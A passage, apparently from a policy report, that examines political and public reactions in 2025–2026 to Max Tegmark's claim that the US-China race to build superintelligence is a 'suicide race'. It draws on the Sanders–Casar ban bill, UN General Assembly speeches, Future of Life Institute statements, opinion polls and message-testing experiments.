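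Critics objected mainly to the guests and the idea of working with them. Besides the criticism from Fox News and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, *The Washington Post* published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Yet within a week *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House and Beijing were considering whether to discuss AI at the coming summit between Trump and Xi, so talking to China was less of a departure from American policy than the critics suggested.

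In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason described the bill in November in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". As that headline suggests, the law would prohibit much more than superintelligence if existing systems already have some of the precursor traits. The bill has not passed, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

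The bill is the closest thing in American politics to Tegmark's remedy, but a vote for it would not show that a legislator accepted the suicide claim. A legislator could support the bill for Tegmark's reason, that an American superintelligence would be worthless to America. He could also support it because he is concerned about jobs or privacy, both of which Sanders raised in April before turning to loss of control.

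### The United Nations in September

By the time world leaders met in New York that September, many people were talking about "pacing" AI. In July, employees of several leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing it. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted companies to be able to slow down later, in case AI systems began to design their successors faster than people could follow, but were not yet asking any company to do so.

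On September 21, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its opening names the benefits of AI, then says that rapid development poses serious risks "if not appropriately managed". According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands, support the appeal.

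AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that world leaders wanted binding safety measures and warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the measures as mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new UN-backed institution.

The leaders thus accepted Tegmark's premise that control is in doubt. But "if not appropriately managed" implies that good management would make the technology safe, and testing is useful only if some systems can pass. Someone who thought that finishing the race meant losing it would ask for a ban instead.

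The speeches the next day were no closer to his view. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "the responsible pacing of AI". Even Stubb, who led the appeal, said countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and that he preferred to cooperate. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, also quotes Ian Bremmer of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, who thought AI could be one of the UN's most meaningful roles but that the UN's power was limited.

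President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for more cooperation and more auditing of models. He also said that a global race to build frontier AI was already under way and that France intended to take part, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). These positions are consistent if his main fear is dependence on foreign companies. When those in the lead hold back, a country that is behind gets time to catch up, whether or not the race is suicidal.

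President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked "a race with no ethical boundaries", the harshest description of the race that Xinhua reported. He blamed a handful of technology companies, which he said were escaping regulation and concentrating power. Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried more that AI's benefits would be shared unevenly.

### Trump's "super intelligence"

Trump took the opposite view from the same stage. He said that the United States was winning the AI race with China and that it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said he would "encourage it, not rein it in". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), his reason was that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". He did promise to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

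Trump dismissed the danger by comparing it to climate change. He claimed that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN report Trump had in mind gave 12 years as the time until warming passed an agreed threshold, and did not predict that everyone would die. Even a real failed prediction would show only that some warnings are wrong, not whether the United States could control what it was racing to build.

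Trump also told the Assembly that artificial intelligence was now officially called "super intelligence". This blurs Tegmark's distinction between controllable tools and a machine that surpasses people. If "super intelligence" means every kind of AI, including programs that analyze X-rays, a call to stop building it sounds like a call to stop building all AI, and a promise to lead in it could refer to any kind of AI.

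According to Borenstein's and Xinhua's reports of the speeches, Trump's opponents argued about oversight, accountability and the sharing of benefits. They took up the call for control, and Guterres also took up the call to slow down, but none of them disputed the value of winning or told Trump that the winning country would also lose. Sanders had come closer to disputing the value of winning in April, but he is one senator and his bill lacks a majority.

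### The institute's replies

In the Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called that week's speeches inspiring and asked for more practical measures, but did not press the leaders to adopt the stronger claim. He wanted every country to require a license before a company develops or releases a system, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, to halt recursive self-improvement, and to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

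Countries without a leading AI company could use the last measure. They cannot stop the race directly, but if enough governments kept reckless products out of their markets, American and Chinese firms would both earn less from them. The lost revenue would not deter a state that wanted superintelligence for its armed forces.

Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies could not manage the risks alone. He warned them not to give the companies a "liability shield" in return for cooperation, and asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. Brakel was preparing for an assurance game, in which each country would stop if it was confident that the other would too, whereas Tegmark has predicted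 that each would stop without being asked.

In their replies, both men wrote of a "race-to-replace", the name Tegmark had used at Sanders's event, and neither used the phrase "suicide race". Aguirre blamed Silicon Valley for the race. That wording suits leaders who are angry at technology companies, but it doesn't help them answer a president who says that America is beating China.

The next large meeting was the UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on November 23. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September appeal. According to the Finnish ministry's account in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, and that countries should share the benefits more evenly.

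## What surveys and experiments show about the public's response

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the phrase "suicide race" changes people's minds. But pollsters have often asked Americans to weigh AI safety against staying ahead of China, and researchers have tested several messages that resemble parts of Tegmark's argument.

### The institute's own poll

According to Blaze Media, Tegmark told Glenn Beck in October 2025 that "less than 5% of Americans actually want a race to superintelligence". The figure almost certainly comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the institute. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

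Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to what Tegmark means by superintelligence. They also read that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Their views on how to develop it were:

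| How to develop superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Answers the firm calls ambiguous | 16% |

Transformer reports the first two figures. Bryson Gillette reports a combined 16% for "normal business processes" and "as quickly as possible", so the 11% was calculated by subtraction.

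This question did not mention a race, so its wording does not quite support Tegmark's sentence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" as supporters of "fast, unregulated development", and Tegmark describes them as people who want a race. But people who chose normal business processes are presumably content for companies to go on competing, so 16% may be a fairer estimate, though that is still only about one adult in six. Tegmark's "less than" has no basis in the published figure, which is 5%.

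Answers also depend on the format of the question. When Bryson Gillette let people support or oppose several approaches separately, 52% of those who work in AI supported "unrestricted development", as did 39% of the adults who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do.

Responses to another question in the same poll fit Tegmark's view less well. Of all respondents, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which it would not be if the race were suicidal. But 66% called the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop it. If everyone rated both reasons, at least a quarter must have accepted both. They seem to regard loss of control as a danger to weigh against a real advantage, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than to Tegmark's.

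People who know more about AI are no closer to Tegmark's view. The highest scorers on the quiz were more likely than the lowest to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI (79% vs. 48%), but also more likely to call international competition a good reason to build it (65% vs. 53%).

The poll supports Tegmark's policy much better than it supports his claim that the competition is a "suicide race". The 30% who say superintelligence should never be built and the 34% who want proof of safety first both agree with him that it should not be built now.

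### Safety first, but ahead of China

In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Yet 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% wanted to keep the rules and also thought the American lead was important.

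Wanting both safety rules and national leadership in AI can be consistent. A person may think the country can keep safety rules and still lead, or may, like Tegmark, want it to lead in useful AI and never build a superintelligence. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show which of these views people hold.

Other pollsters put more emphasis on the downsides of caution. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters chose strict rules even if these slowed innovation, while 20% chose fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this made AI riskier. Balara (2025) reports that in a Fox News poll that December, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

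In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might let China take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still chose the rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them.

So most voters favor caution even when a pollster tells them that the country could lose something by it. They don't need to believe that the race is suicidal, and the pollsters seem to assume that it isn't, because they present the lead as worth having. But the pollsters also describe losing the lead in mild terms, and none describes a rival about to gain the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner fears.

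Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to support developing a weapon if a rival has developed it first. In the same Gallup research, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had already developed such weapons. However, an autonomous weapon normally remains useful to its owner, unlike the superintelligence Tegmark describes.

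America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, also found that the threat of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions on American AI. A plurality of respondents thought that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only a minority wanted rapid development.

It is harder to say how much Americans care about winning. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win. But RAND did not mention any danger in the question or ask what people would give up to win, so they could give a high rating without weighing either.

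Pew Research Center's answer scale produced a less enthusiastic result. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults that June, in which 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too important or not at all important. Only 26% of adults under 30 chose one of the top two answers, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), although rankings of models put the United States ahead. An argument for using a lead wisely may mean little to Americans who believe their country is behind.

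Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, over no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards over the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, had told TIME that in an earlier poll, stopping AI development was "not seen as an option" and people wanted guardrails instead.

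In the same 2026 survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is nearly Tegmark's position, but people tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and this one was presented without an alternative. He would probably win more support by calling his plan a safety standard than a prohibition, the word used in the Future of Life Institute's statement.

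Chinese opinion gets less attention. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes Beijing will restrain its companies, but the question didn't mention superintelligence or a race. Tegmark's prediction about Beijing also doesn't depend on public opinion.

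### Experiments with the message

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the closest test of Tegmark's argument several years before he made it. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they told every respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
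- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An article gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

A control group read no article. According to GovAI's *Appendix B* and *Appendix C*, the 2,000 participants had an equal chance of being assigned to any group, so each group had about 500 people.

All participants then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Musk's warning reduced agreement with the first statement by 27%. The articles otherwise had very little effect, and even Musk's warning did not noticeably increase support for cooperation.

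This result partly supports Tegmark's plan, which starts without a deal. A warning that the race itself was dangerous made people less willing to race, but no keener on a deal. However, only one of the six comparisons (three articles, each tested on two statements) showed a clear effect, and Hawking's version of much the same warning had no clear effect. The difference could come from the messenger, the wording or chance.

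The experiment also can't show the effect of replacing "arms race" with another name, because even the control group read about an arms race. The catastrophe in the experiment was a war between countries, not a loss of control over AI. The respondents were judging military AI in general, years before ChatGPT, so their answers may not apply to superintelligence now.

Zhang and Dafoe found a mixture of views that later polls also found. Support for investing was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperating (−0.05). Readers of Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. When a message like Tegmark's works, perhaps it does so by making people notice that they may have to choose between them.

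Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive and that an AI takeover is too far from anyone's experience to feel real. Their example of a message likely to fail is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". "Suicide race" is also about death, so it would probably have the same problem. However, they were looking for messages that would mobilize people, and an argument that doesn't do that might still change how an official thinks about China.

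A real incident seems to make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of, and saw a "sizable persuasive effect".

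The second script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also too small to give a reliable effect size. The finding is still plausible, and it suggests that people may accept Tegmark's phrase more readily in 2026 than they did in 2023.

Some of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. They were reasoning like players in an assurance game, who cooperate if they expect the others to, and calling the competition a "suicide race" gives them no reason to expect that China will.

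Tegmark's comparison with nuclear war may put some people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collected comments from people who rejected the 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities noted that such people might still support action on AI, since their objection was to the comparison.

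A longer argument can change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who knew less about the subject shifted more. But the attendees had chosen to come, and a starting estimate of 50% is hardly typical. The survey did not test whether the change lasted, or whether attendees now thought America should stop even if China didn't.

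### Counts of race and danger in the news

Researchers have counted how often journalists present AI as a competition, but mostly in articles from before Tegmark's claim. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million LexisNexis articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition between great powers, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, according to CSET, their research center at Georgetown University. CSET's earlier study, *Mainframes*, covered more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019.

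Tegmark was therefore arguing against a frame journalists already knew. Imbrie and colleagues did not count loss of control as a separate frame, and killer robots are only a rough substitute because an army can use a killer robot and still control it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) comes closer to counting catastrophe frames. It covers 5,846 articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and uses a partly automated method to identify words associated with a type of situation, such as a warning or a risk. Frames related to danger became more common after the launch, as did unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers".

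The increase suggests more talk about danger, though not always more fear, because the word "safe" also triggers one of the danger frames. The period includes the pause letter and Tegmark's essay in *TIME*, so some of the change may be due to campaigners rather than ChatGPT. The study does not count how many articles about danger also described a race with China.

The worry about control is older. Fast and Horvitz analyzed 30 years of *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for better healthcare. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which cites their analysis, describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. Although published in 2026, *Disappointment or hype* by Vicsek et al. analyzed 208 pieces from three leading American newspapers, all from the year before generative AI took off.
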